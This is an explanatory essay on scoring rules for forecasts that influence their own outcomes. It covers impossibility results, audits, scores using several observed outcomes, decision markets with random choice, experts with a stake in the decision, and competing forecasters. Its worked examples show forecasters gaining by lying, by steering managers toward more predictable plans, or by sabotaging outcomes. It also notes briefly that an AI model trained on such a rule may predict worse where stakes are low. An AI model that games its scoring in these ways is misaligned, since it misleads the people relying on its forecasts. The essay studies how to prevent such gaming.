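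The drawback is that the rule barely rewards accuracy over most of its range. With K = 20, an error that costs the employee $1,000 when the real chance is 80% costs her less than five cents when it is 30%. To cut the maximum error from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, the firm would need K = 200, and the ratio of those two costs would rise from about 22,000 to more than 10^43. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no one could sensibly pay a human expert this way, and that an AI model trained on such a rule might predict much worse where the stakes are low.

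They also prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. Suppose a proper rule keeps the error below ε whenever the influence is at most L. Consider the cost of overstating the real probability by 4ε/(L + 1). Between any two probabilities p_l and p_h that are not too close to 0 or 1, the highest such cost is at least

[L/(2L + 6)] × [3(L + 1)/(L + 3)]^((L + 1)(p_h − p_l)/(8ε) − 5/2)

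times the lowest. The proof uses worlds in which a higher forecast makes the event less likely. To stop the forecaster from gaining by a small lie in any of these worlds, the stake has to grow by a fixed proportion over every short interval, and this growth compounds.

For L = 1 and probabilities between 25% and 75%, the formula gives a ratio of about 7 if the permitted error is one percentage point, and more than 10^20 if it is a tenth of a point. The exponential rule's ratio is about 5 × 10^21 for a permitted error of one point. So a milder rule might exist for a firm that can tolerate an error of about one point, but not for one that wants much greater precision.

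### What a third outcome changes

With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, however extreme its stakes.

Suppose the product can ship on time, ship a month late or be cancelled. If the posted forecast moves probability from a month's delay to cancellation, the team gets worried and works harder, which makes on-time shipping more likely. An employee with a stake in on-time shipping therefore has a reason to overstate the risk of cancellation. With two outcomes, the probability she lies about is also the one she has a stake in, so a rule can punish the lie by making her stake change quickly. With three, she can lie about how probability is divided between delay and cancellation, while her stake is in on-time shipping.

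Steeper stakes don't help, because they increase the gain from lying as much as the penalty. The possible forecasts can be drawn as a triangle, with G as a bowl above it. A level curve joins forecasts that have the same honest expected score. Suppose the employee moves her report along a level curve, and the real probabilities move uphill in response, towards higher scores. For a small lie, her gain is proportional to L times the steepness of the bowl. Her penalty for inaccuracy depends on the steepness times how quickly the uphill direction turns as she moves along the curve. The steepness cancels, which leaves an error of roughly L times the radius of the curve's bend. An exponential rule makes the bowl steeper but doesn't change that radius.

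A rule with tiny errors everywhere would need level curves that bend tightly everywhere, which convexity makes impossible. Oesterheld and colleagues draw a circle in the middle of the triangle, find the point on it where G is highest and follow the level curve through that point. Because G is convex, the curve encloses the circle and touches it there, so at that point it can't bend more sharply than the circle. They construct a world that responds to false reports along this stretch of the curve, and show that some false report scores higher than every nearly accurate one.

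When influence is weak, the error proven to be unavoidable is only about 0.013L, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. For L = 0.2, that is 0.0026, equivalent to wrongly moving less than a fifth of a percentage point from one outcome to another. The quadratic rule guarantees only that the distance won't exceed about 0.115. The best possible guarantee lies between these figures, so a rule with a tolerable error may still exist.

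The firm can't avoid the theorem by splitting the forecast into two yes/no questions for the same employee, such as whether the product will ship on time and whether it will ship at all. The sum of two proper scores is itself a proper rule for the three-outcome forecast, so the theorem still applies. The employee can distort one answer to influence the event the other asks about.

### Correct conditional forecasts that don't pay

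These guarantees also require a finite influence bound, which doesn't exist when people respond to a threshold. In such cases the principal can change the question, as the health authority did when it asked for the chance of an outbreak with and without distancing.

Boeken and colleagues work out when this is enough. Suppose the forecast affects the outcome only through one variable, such as whether the authority imposes distancing, and no hidden factor influences both that variable and the outcome. Then the chance of an outbreak for a given value of the variable is the same whatever anyone forecasts, so a correct conditional forecast always exists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes conditional forecasts of this kind when it projects temperatures for each scenario of future emissions.

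Boeken and colleagues also prove the converse. If the causal structure leaves open any path from the forecast to the outcome that avoids A, then some model with that structure has no correct forecast. For example, an alarming forecast might keep people at home even without a distancing order. Asking separately about the two policies would not remove this effect, which could make every forecast false.

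Conditioning on the right variable ensures that there is a correct forecast for the forecaster to report. But she may still score better by misreporting it, because she is scored only on the value of A that comes about, and some values make the outcome easier to predict than others.

Suppose managers are considering adding engineers to a late project. The project has a 50% chance of shipping on time without them but only a 25% chance with them, because the newcomers would slow everyone down. The managers don't know this. They will hire the engineers if the forecast puts the chance of success at 40% or less without them and at 40% or more with them. The numbers come from an example by Boeken and colleagues, converted here to the quadratic rule used above.

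| Forecast without engineers | Forecast with engineers | What the managers do | Real chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | Don't hire | 50% | 0.50 |
| 40% (false) | 40% (false) | Hire | 25% | 0.58 |

The second row is the employee's best option, although both of its forecasts are wrong, including the one the firm can check. If she corrected the forecast for the project with engineers to 25%, the managers wouldn't hire them, and she would have to predict an outcome with an even chance, which is harder.

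Adding some randomness to the decision doesn't solve the problem. If the managers decide by coin toss a third of the time and otherwise follow their rule, the false forecasts still earn more than the true ones (0.56 versus 0.52).

Boeken and colleagues turn this into a general impossibility theorem. It covers every causal model in which the outcome, given A, doesn't depend on the forecast. They prove it separately for models in which the forecast fixes A with certainty and for models in which every value of A always keeps some chance. The rule must satisfy one condition: there are two distributions, a and b, and a false report r, for which

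S(a, a) < S(r, b) < S(b, b)

In other words, a slightly wrong forecast of something predictable scores better than a perfect forecast of something less predictable. Every strictly proper rule satisfies this condition, because its honest expected score isn't constant and a small enough error lowers the score very little. By the theorem, the rule isn't even weakly proper over these models. In at least one of them, every forecast that is correct about the values of A that can occur scores lower than some false forecast.

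The proof makes the choice of A depend on the forecast, so that a truthful forecast scores less than a false one. Suppose outcomes follow a without the engineers and b with them, and the managers hire them only if the forecast of outcomes with the engineers is exactly r. A truthful forecaster reports b, so the managers don't hire the engineers and she earns S(a, a). If she reports r instead, the managers hire them and she earns S(r, b), which is more. She can never earn the top score, S(b, b), because the managers don't hire the engineers when she reports b. For models in which every option must have some chance of being chosen, the proof has the choice ignore the forecast half the time, and makes hiring rare enough in that half that honesty still scores less.

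Managers who react to one exact number are contrived, though the thresholds in the hiring example are plausible. The theorem is a worst-case result. A principal who doesn't know how people will respond to a forecast can't rely on any standard scoring rule, but the theorem doesn't estimate how often the forecaster will find a lie that raises the expected score. Knowing how people will respond can help a lot. For example, if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best according to a known utility, a score based on that utility makes honesty optimal again.

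### A flat fee and an audit

Chan adds an audit as a second way to catch a false forecast. In Chan's model, an event has probability p before anyone makes a forecast. The forecaster reports p̂, and the forecast changes the probability in one of two ways. Under "drift", the probability moves towards the forecast, to αp̂ + (1 − α)p. Under "reversion", confident forecasts move the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who looks sure to win stay at home. The forecaster then faces the audit, with an expected fine that grows with the gap between p̂ and p, for example c(p̂ − p)².

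Adding the audit to a strictly proper rule reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Chan proves that, however large c is, reporting p is not optimal in either model unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected fine and the rule's own penalty both grow with the square of the lie, so a small enough lie still benefits the forecaster.

The employee with the posted forecast is a case of drift, with α = 0.2 and p = 30%. Without an audit, Chan's formula for the quadratic rule gives a report of 23.3%. If the expected fine for a lie equals the rule's penalty for an error of the same size, she reports 27.5%. If the expected fine is ten times that penalty, she reports 29.6%.

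Chan also compared the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules numerically. Under drift, no rule came closest to the truth at every probability. Under reversion, the quadratic and spherical rules did better than the logarithmic one, and forecasters lied in the opposite direction, towards 50%. A principal who doesn't know which way the public will react can't tell which rule to choose or how to correct the forecasts.

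Chan solves this by dropping the scoring rule and keeping the audit. The forecaster receives a fixed fee k, and her expected payoff is k − c(p̂ − p)², which is highest at p̂ = p. Her fee is the same whatever the outcome, so she has no stake in what happens, and the strength of her influence no longer matters.

This works only if the auditor knows p, or at least has evidence that tracks it. Chan acknowledges this and notes that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true probability. If the firm knew p, it wouldn't need the forecast. The scheme makes more sense if the auditor can discover what the forecaster privately believed. Chan gives the example of a financial institution that misreports an economic figure and has to hand over its documents. That kind of audit can catch a lie, but someone who did no research and honestly reported 50% would pass it and collect the full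 fee.

The audit also compares the forecast with the probability as it stood before publication. This makes no difference under drift, where publishing the current probability leaves it unchanged, but it matters under reversion. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning before the forecast, publishing 90% lowers the real chance to about 64%. The forecaster passes the audit, but the forecast badly misleads readers who rely on it. A forecast of about 78% would have matched the candidate's chance after publication, but the audit would have penalised it.

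### Scoring one forecast against several outcomes

A principal who can observe several outcomes under the same forecast can measure its accuracy without knowing the real probability in advance. Boeken and colleagues propose basing the forecaster's reward on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes it causes.

Two outcomes are enough for a yes/no forecast. Suppose the firm sends out thousands of similar parcels, posts a single forecast f of the share that will arrive on time, and later picks two parcels at random. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a parcel that arrived on time and 0 for one that didn't. The firm pays

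−(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)

If the real chance is q, each bracket averages q − f. The draws are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the employee expects −(q − f)². A forecast of 30% gives these payments:

| The two parcels | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both on time | −0.49 |
| One on time, one late | +0.21 |
| Both late | −0.09 |

When the real chance is 30%, the three cases have probabilities of 9%, 42% and 49%, and the average payment is zero. Accurate forecasts of 5%, 50% or 100% also average zero. Making every parcel late would raise her score under the quadratic rule, but it gains her nothing here because she already earns the highest possible average.

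The formula is the ordinary squared error with one correction. The average of (y₁ − f)² and (y₂ − f)², minus ½(y₁ − y₂)², equals (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f). The subtracted term estimates the variance q(1 − q), so it cancels the penalty for uncertainty. A single outcome isn't enough to estimate the variance. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) explains more generally that no loss function that uses a single observation can elicit a variance, but one that uses two independent observations can.

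The score also removes the employee's reason to distort a forecast that influences its own outcome. If her posted forecast affects the parcels as it affected the product, reporting 30% earns zero, and reporting the 23.3% she previously preferred loses about 0.003. In the bank example, all three honest forecasts would earn the same score, so a forecaster would have no reason to prefer or avoid the one that ruins the bank.

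A version of the two-draw score works for any number of outcomes, and its expected value is minus the squared distance between the forecast and the real distribution. If the firm wants the employee to care which outcome she brings about, it can add a bonus of a·u_i, averaged over the observed outcomes. An honest employee then expects aU(q), where U(q) is the firm's expected utility, so no plan that lowers this utility can give her a higher expected payoff than leaving things alone and reporting honestly. This achieves both strict honesty and alignment, even with three outcomes, which no rule based on a single observed outcome can do. But if the forecast itself affects the outcome, the bonus gives her a reason to lie a little, because she again has a stake in what happens.

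Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026) prove in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* that scoring the gap makes correct forecasts optimal whenever a correct forecast exists. When none exists, the forecaster can only make the error smaller. In their example, an event has an 80% chance if nobody intervenes and a 25% chance if somebody does, and a forecast above 50% triggers the intervention. The forecaster does best by reporting just over 50%, which is still about 25 points too high.

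Conditional forecasts solve this problem, and scoring the gap supplies the incentive they lack. In the hiring example, the true forecasts of 50% and 25% now earn zero, and the false pair loses 0.0225. The firm would have to see at least two outcomes for each option the managers use, for instance by applying the same decision to many similar projects. The employee still has no strict reason to be truthful about an option the managers never use.

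### When repeated outcomes are not enough

A product launch, an election or a run on a particular bank happens once, so the principal gets only one draw. Next year's launch can't serve as a second draw, because it will have a different chance of success and probably a different forecast. The method suits forecasts that cover many cases, such as a hospital's estimate of the survival rate for a large group of patients.

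The draws also have to be independent from the forecaster's point of view. If they tend to go the same way, the two-draw score falls by their covariance, and she can gain by removing it. This can happen even with randomly chosen parcels if she doesn't know the real rate. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Her best report is 50%, with an expected score of −0.09. She can raise this to zero by finding out the rate, which is what the firm wants, but also by making every parcel late. The score therefore still rewards her for reducing her own ignorance, though not for reducing chance variation between parcels. *Elicitability* (2025) shows that two observations from the same experiment also let a principal elicit the variance of a forecaster's belief about such a rate. The firm could therefore pay her to reveal how unsure she is, but she would still have an incentive to become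 more certain.

She may also want to make a wrong forecast come true. If she reports 30% and the on-time rate unexpectedly rises to 50%, her expected score drops to −0.04. She could restore it to zero by holding parcels back until only 30% arrive on time, much as the software worker idled until the forecast date.

With only two draws, the payments are very noisy. At a real chance of 30%, an honest employee's payment has a standard deviation of 0.21, while a ten-point lie lowers her average payment by only 0.01. Boeken and colleagues show that the noise doesn't matter to a forecaster who maximises her expected score. An employee who dislikes risk would again have a reason to make the outcome predictable, because her honest payment is certain to be zero only if the parcels are all on time or all late. With twenty draws, the standard deviation falls to about 0.015.

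More draws call for a more general formula. If a share p̂ of n outcomes are successes, Boeken and colleagues estimate the gap as

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Without the second term, the average would exceed the true gap by q(1 − q)/n. The forecaster could reduce this excess by making the event more certain, so the old incentive would return in a weaker form. A similar correction for numerical outcomes, such as temperatures, uses the average distance between draws. For the logarithmic rule, no fixed number of draws allows an exact correction, because the average of any such payment is a polynomial in q and Shannon's entropy isn't.

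Boeken and colleagues tested the estimates by simulating the hiring example, including its occasional coin toss, as an abstract choice between two options. They compared the correct forecasts of 50% and 25% with false ones of 70% and 45%, using between 2 and 46 outcomes at a time. The true gap is zero for the correct pair and 0.04 for the false pair. The corrected formula was right on average, as the proof requires. A simpler estimate, which substituted observed frequencies for the real probabilities, was biased in small samples and improved as the samples grew. Because the forecasts were fixed in advance, the simulations checked the arithmetic of the scores but didn't test how a human or machine forecaster would respond to them.

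## What happens when someone acts on the forecast?

Scoring a forecast against several outcomes doesn't help a firm that makes a decision only once. Suppose the managers of a late project can either keep the current team or add engineers. They ask an employee to estimate the chance of shipping on time under each plan, then adopt the plan with the higher forecast. She can't change the product herself, so she can influence the outcome only by changing which plan they choose.

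Othman and Sandholm (2010) show in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* how a forecaster can exploit this. In their example, the real chances of success are 50% and 25%, and the forecaster is paid 1 plus the base-10 logarithmic score.

| Forecast, current team | Forecast, more engineers | Plan adopted | Real chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | Current team | 50% | 0.70 |
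| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | More engineers | 25% | 0.756 |

The employee earns more by understating the better plan's chance of success, because failure under the worse plan is easier to predict. The quadratic rule gives her the same incentive, since her expected score is 0.50 if she is honest and 0.625 if she lies. The only forecast the managers can check is exactly right, so her record will look excellent even though she has halved the project's chance of success.

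Boeken and colleagues give a similar example about traffic. If jams are hard to predict on one road and easy to predict on another, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam on the first road. Every driver then takes the second, so nobody learns that the first would have been clear.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

The firm might make the payment depend on both forecasts. Othman and Sandholm's first theorem shows that no such payment rule can make honesty about both plans strictly best if the managers use a deterministic decision rule, meaning the same forecasts always lead to the same choice.

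The proof uses two reports, P and Q, that both lead the managers to keep the current team. They give the same forecast for that team and differ only in what they predict for the engineers. The employee's payment depends on how the current team does, and the team's chance of success is the same whether P or Q is true. Each report's expected score is therefore also the same whether P or Q is true. Strict honesty would require P to have a higher expected score than Q when P is true and a lower one when Q is true, which is impossible.

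Such a pair of reports always exists. Suppose each of the two forecasts in a report can be only 20%, 50% or 80%, so there are nine possible reports. If there were no such pair, each forecast for the current team could appear in at most one report that leads the managers to keep that team. At most three reports could then lead to that choice, and by the same reasoning at most three could lead the managers to add engineers. That would leave at least three reports with no decision. The same counting works for more than two plans and for any number of outcomes.

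The firm may not mind, since it has little use for an accurate forecast of a plan it was right to reject. Othman and Sandholm therefore propose a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness. Lying about the plan that the managers adopt must lower the employee's expected score, and lying about the others must never raise it. Chen and Kash later adjusted the definition to allow for ties. For example, if both plans have a 50% chance of success and the employee reports 40% for one of them, the managers adopt the other and her expected score is the same as if she had been honest.

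### Success has to pay more than failure

Even the weaker standard rules out the most familiar scoring rules. Boeken and colleagues, generalising another of Othman and Sandholm's theorems, show that under a proper rule the forecasts for rejected plans can affect the payment only through the managers' choice of plan. So we can treat the payment as an ordinary score for the adopted plan. If that plan's chance of success is p, an honest forecast earns an expected score of G(p).

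Suppose the plans' real chances of success are a and b, where a is larger and both are above zero. If the employee reports both honestly, the managers adopt the better plan and she earns G(a). If she reports the worse plan's chance truthfully but puts the better plan's chance just below it, the managers adopt the worse plan and she earns G(b). To ensure that this lie never earns her more than honesty, G(a) must be at least G(b), so the curve can't fall as the chance of success rises.

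The curve must also be strictly convex. When the alternative has no chance of success, the managers adopt the same plan whatever positive chance the employee gives it, so she faces the ordinary forecasting problem. A strictly convex curve that never falls must always rise. Its slope at the reported chance is the payment for success minus the payment for failure, so success must pay more than failure after every forecast above zero.

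No symmetric scoring rule is even quasi-strictly proper when the principal picks the option with the highest reported chance of success (Othman and Sandholm, Theorem 6). A symmetric rule gives the same score for success after a forecast of p as for failure after a forecast of 1 − p, so after a forecast of 50% it gives success and failure the same score. The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules are all symmetric.

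The rule with G(p) = p² qualifies, and it also stops an employee from sabotaging a project with two outcomes. In the example, she expects 0.25 if she is honest and 0.0625 if she talks down the current team. This protection holds when the firm pays one forecaster for her own forecasts, but the incentive to steer can return if the firm pays her for improving on someone else's forecasts.

Chen and Kash give a more general recipe that works with any strictly convex curve h. The managers adopt the plan with the highest value of h, and the scoring rule uses h as G. The result is always quasi-strictly proper. The quadratic rule's curve is highest for forecasts furthest from 50%, so that rule would work for managers who always wanted the most predictable plan. It fails here because the managers want the plan most likely to succeed.

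### Selling the expert shares in the project

The firm has to give up more when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principal always follows the expert's recommendation. They call a rule proper if the expert can do no better than to recommend the best action and forecast its outcome truthfully.

One of the paper's examples shows why an ordinary accuracy score fails. The best action makes all m possible outcomes equally likely, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast scores 1/m if the best action is taken and 1 if the bad action is taken. With ten outcomes, an expert scores 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

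The aligned rule 2mu_i − m², where m is now the reported expected utility of the chosen action, avoids this problem. Chen and Kash describe it as quasi-strictly proper, but with three or more outcomes, misreporting the probabilities lowers the expected score only if it changes m. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from extreme cases, no rule that elicits good recommendations can elicit more than m about the outcome of the recommended action.

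By the continuity argument used earlier for sabotage, an honest expert must earn the same expected score, K, for recommending any action with a given expected utility. Suppose the recommended action has the outcome distribution a, but the expert reports b, which has the same expected utility and gives some chance to every outcome that a does. We can write b as a mixture of a and a third distribution, c, which must also have that expected utility. An expert who reports b when b is true earns K, so K is a weighted average of what she would earn by reporting b if a were true and if c were true. Neither amount can exceed K, because an honest report would earn K in each case. Both must therefore equal K, so when a is true, she earns the same expected score by reporting b as by reporting a.

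Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Each share pays, say, $1 per unit of the principal's utility. If the firm only gives her shares, she has a reason to recommend the best plan but none to reveal what she thinks it is worth. The firm can learn her estimate by offering to sell her more shares at a rising price.

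The rule 2mu_i − m² does this. An expert who reports m in effect buys 2m shares for a total of m². The price per share, in dollars, rises as she buys and is always half the number of shares she already holds, so she keeps buying until it reaches what she thinks a share is worth. If she values a share at $0.50, she buys one share for $0.25 and expects a profit of $0.25. If she values it at $0.20, she buys 0.4 of a share for $0.04. The firm can therefore work out her estimate from the number of shares she buys.

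The price schedule can't depend on which plan she recommends, because she might then favour a plan with cheaper shares. She also can't sell shares short, since she would then profit from bad advice. The same rules keep a forecaster from tampering with a product, because recommending a worse plan and damaging a good one both give the principal a worse distribution of outcomes.

The result depends on the principal caring only about expected utility. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) consider more general preferences over outcome distributions. Leaving aside a technical condition, they prove that some scoring rule can elicit the principal's preferred action exactly when a convex function can represent those preferences. If the function is strictly convex, the rule can also make an honest forecast of the whole distribution strictly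 best. But a principal with such preferences would dislike uncertainty for its own sake, valuing a coin toss between two equally good distributions less than either one. A firm that maximises expected utility would be indifferent between the coin toss and either distribution, so it can't use this solution.

### Choosing at random

A firm that wants honest forecasts for every plan can give each plan some chance of being the one it adopts. Randomness alone isn't enough, as the earlier hiring example showed. The firm also has to divide her score by the chance of the plan it actually took. If it takes plan a with probability φ(a), the payment is

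S(p_a, i)/φ(a)

where p_a is her forecast for that plan and i is the outcome. Her expected payment is then

Σ φ(a) × S(p_a, q_a)/φ(a) = Σ S(p_a, q_a)

where q_a is the real distribution of outcomes under plan a. The probabilities cancel, and she expects the same total as if the firm could try every plan and score each forecast separately. Since her expected payment no longer depends on which plan is likely to win, she has nothing to gain by steering the choice.

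For example, suppose the managers adopt the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10%, and score her with the quadratic rule. If she honestly forecasts 50% for the current team and 25% for adding engineers, she earns 0.50 + 0.625 = 1.125 on average. If she instead reports 20% for the current team, the managers will usually add the engineers, but her expected total falls to 0.945. It falls because they still keep the current team one time in ten, and the firm then multiplies the penalty for her lie by ten.

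Chen and colleagues compare this to grading an exam with time for only one question per student. Students will neglect questions that are less likely to be graded. The grader can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and counting the less likely ones more heavily.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues use this method to build markets in which several experts forecast the effects of each action. They also prove that honesty is strictly the best strategy in such a market only if every action has a positive chance of being chosen after every possible report. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but the paper shows that any report that rules out an action is arbitrarily close to one that leaves every action possible.

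A rule from Chen and Kash illustrates such an exception. The managers choose between two plans with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success, r₁ and r₂. They pay 2(r₁ + r₂) − r₁² − r₂² for success and −r₁² − r₂² for failure. If the real chances are q₁ and q₂, the expected payment is

(2r₁q₁ − r₁²) + (2r₂q₂ − r₂²)

which is highest only when both forecasts are true. A forecast of 0% for one plan rules it out, but a false 0% still lowers the expected payment. The payments also stay small, at 1.19 for success and −0.31 for failure when the forecasts are 50% and 25%. In return, the managers adopt the worse plan a third of the time, so the project's chance of success drops from 50% to about 42%.

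### The price of random choice

The firm can take the worse plan less often if it accepts more extreme payments. The table uses the quadratic rule and honest forecasts of 50% and 25%. The employee's expected score is 1.125 in every row.

| Chance of adopting the worse plan | Overall chance of success | Range of possible scores | Standard deviation of her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | −2 to 2 | 0.6 |
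| 10% | 47.5% | −10 to 10 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 49.75% | −100 to 100 | 7.5 |

Chen and colleagues prove that in a decision market, the firm's possible loss has no limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. The expected payment doesn't depend on these probabilities, so they advise a risk-neutral firm to give its preferred action the highest probability at which its budget still covers the worst-case loss.

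A firm with a fixed budget has to weaken the incentive instead. Suppose it can't pay or fine the employee more than $1,000. If it takes the worse plan 10% of the time, a point of score can be worth at most $100, and misreporting either plan's chances by ten percentage points costs her $2 on average. At 1%, the same misreport costs her 20 cents. An employee who dislikes risk may also care more about the rare, large payments than about these small differences.

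Other ways of organising the payments can change who bears the risk. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), experts trade securities instead of reporting probabilities. Their expected payoffs match those of the scoring rule, but their actual payoffs differ. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the market creator's risk to a risk-neutral third party. The principal must still sometimes take bad actions.

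That may be tolerable for a company choosing between two advertisements, but not for a surgeon choosing between two operations. It is also hard to promise. Once the forecasts show that a plan is bad, the managers would rather not risk taking it, and if the employee expects them to back out, she again has a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the managers don't have to fix the probabilities in advance. They can read the forecasts first, as long as they then give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the score by the chance they gave the action they took.

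The firm needs to know those chances exactly. This is easy if the managers draw lots, but not if the forecast goes to thousands of drivers who each choose a road. Boeken and colleagues point out that the principal would then need an unbiased estimate of 1 divided by each probability, and that it is unclear whether such an estimate exists.

Random choice also doesn't stop an employee from interfering with the product, and the larger payments can strengthen her incentive to do so. Suppose the managers had a 10% chance of adding engineers and did so. After honestly forecasting a 25% chance of success, she gets 8.75 if the project fails and −1.25 if it succeeds. Making failure certain raises her expected score by 2.5, compared with 0.25 if the firm hadn't scaled the payments. If the chance of adding engineers had been 1%, she would gain 25. The method therefore suits outside forecasters better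 than people who work on the project.

This method works best when the same kind of decision comes up often, so that the large payments average out and an occasional bad choice does little damage. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated one such case, a contextual bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses an action after seeing some information about the situation and learns only the result of the action taken. They scored the agents' probability reports with strictly proper rules for decisions, which allowed the agents to learn to solve the problem.

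### When the plans are known to differ in value

The managers can avoid choosing at random if they know that no two plans are nearly equal in value. Boeken and colleagues start by scoring the forecaster by the utility that the decision-maker gets. This makes honesty optimal if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the forecasts affect the outcome only through that choice. However, any false forecast that leads to the same action gets the same score.

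They then add a small bonus for accuracy. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and S′ is a strictly proper score for the chosen action, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as well. If the expected utilities of any two actions always differ by more than Δ, the rule

u_i + Δ·S′

makes an honest forecast for the chosen action strictly best. By steering the decision-maker to a worse action, the forecaster loses more than Δ in utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy pay, so she recommends the best action. Once that is settled, the bonus rewards her for forecasting its whole distribution correctly.

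This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, because their proof compares actions whose expected utilities are arbitrarily close, and the known gap rules those out. Boeken and colleagues suggest that the assumption may hold when someone is deciding whether to take a "high-risk, high-reward" action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

Suppose the firm again values shipping on time at 1, a month's delay at 0.5 and cancellation at 0. A new component gives the project an even chance of shipping on time or being cancelled, while an old one gives it an 80% chance of a month's delay and a 20% chance of cancellation. The new component's expected utility is 0.5 and the old one's is 0.4. If the managers know that these utilities differ by more than 0.05, they can set Δ at 0.05 and rescale the quadratic score. The employee then expects a score of about 0.54 if she steers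 them to the new component and 0.44 if she steers them to the old one, so she supports the better plan.

If the managers are wrong about the gap, the employee may not steer them to the better component. Suppose the old component actually has only a 2% risk of cancellation, which raises its expected utility to 0.49. She now expects 0.539 from the old component and 0.5375 from the new one, so she steers them to the old one and the firm loses 0.01 in expected utility. Her accuracy pay can never outweigh a loss of more than Δ = 0.05, so the firm can't lose more than that from this mistake.

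A small Δ limits the damage but leaves little reward for accuracy. With Δ at 0.05, an employee who wrongly moves ten percentage points of probability from one outcome to another loses only 0.0005 units of utility, or $5 if the firm pays her $10,000 per unit. The known gap also applies only to the plans the managers are considering. An employee who can alter the product herself may be able to create a slightly worse but much more predictable plan, and the bonus could reward her for it.

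### When the forecaster has a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about her payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* considers a forecaster who also has a personal interest in the principal's decision. In its example, a small-town mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and the local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

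Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster gets $200 if that happens. The mayor also pays her $500 for each point of the quadratic score. If she believes the chance of rain is 30%, reporting 41% lowers her expected payment for the score by about $12 but earns her the $200.

The mayor can remove this incentive by deducting $200 from her payment whenever he rents the hall. Her total income is then the quadratic score, so honesty is strictly best. The paper proves that every proper payment is an ordinary proper score minus the forecaster's private benefit from the decision. She doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide, as long as she can check the decision afterwards.

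The mayor must also give her a reason to take part. At $200 a point, if she believes the chance of rain is 50%, her expected score is $100, and after the deduction she would owe the mayor $100 on average. She might prefer to say nothing and hope that he rents the hall anyway. To prevent this regardless of what she expects him to do, her expected score from an honest forecast must never be less than her benefit from the decision she likes best. At $500 a point, that score is never below $250, which is enough.

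The cheapest proper payment that meets this condition gives her $200 if the mayor chooses the park and nothing if he rents the hall. It removes her reason to lie but gives her no reason to be accurate. More generally, the principal may have to pay as much as the largest difference the decision could make to the forecaster. This is cheap if she cares much less about the decision than the principal does, or if they usually want the same thing.

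The mayor may not know exactly what the hall is worth to her. If he knows each of her possible benefits to within δ dollars, she can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if he always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Suppose he thinks the hall is worth between $150 and $250 to her and deducts $200, but it is worth $250. She still gains $50 if he chooses the hall. At $500 a point, she will exaggerate the risk of rain whenever she believes it is between about 18% and 40%. At $5,000 a point, that range narrows to between about 33% and 40%. Those lies do less harm, because near 40% the mayor hardly minds which venue he chooses.

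The mayor can always check the forecast because his choice doesn't affect the weather, but the firm's choice of plan affects whether the product ships on time. If the employee would personally benefit from one of the plans, the firm can deduct that benefit from a payment that is proper for decisions, such as a share in the project. But any error in the deduction can distort her advice. If her share is worth $100 for each percentage point of success and the firm underestimates her private benefit by $500, she may recommend a plan whose chance of success is up to five percentage points lower.

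## Can competition between forecasters remove the incentive?

A single forecaster can gain by steering the managers towards the more predictable plan. The firm can remove that gain by asking two employees who know the same things and paying each her own score minus the other's. An outcome that is easier to predict then raises both scores equally, so the difference stays the same. Hudson (2025) proves in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a principal who pays this way can always take the best action and get an honest forecast of its outcome, without writing any preferences into the scoring rule. Boeken and colleagues name this kind of competition as one way around their impossibility theorem.

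Suppose Ann and Ben both forecast the late project. The chance of shipping on time is 50% with the current team and 25% with extra engineers, and both of them know it. If the managers adopt a plan whose real chance of success is q, and Ann gave it a chance of a, her expected quadratic score is 1 − 2(a − q)² − 2q(1 − q). Ben's score for a forecast of b has the same last term, so when the firm subtracts his score from hers, she expects

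2(b − q)² − 2(a − q)²

The penalty for uncertainty has disappeared. If Ben is honest, the first term is zero too, and Ann's payment depends only on her own error. Earlier, the firm could pay for accuracy alone only if it knew q or saw several outcomes. With Ben's forecast, it needs only one outcome.

When the two disagree about a plan, the managers believe whoever is more optimistic. Ben's expected payment is always the opposite of Ann's.

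| Ann's forecasts (current team, engineers) | Ben's forecasts | Plan adopted | Ann's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Current team | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Current team | −0.18 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Engineers | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | Engineers | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | Engineers | −0.245 |

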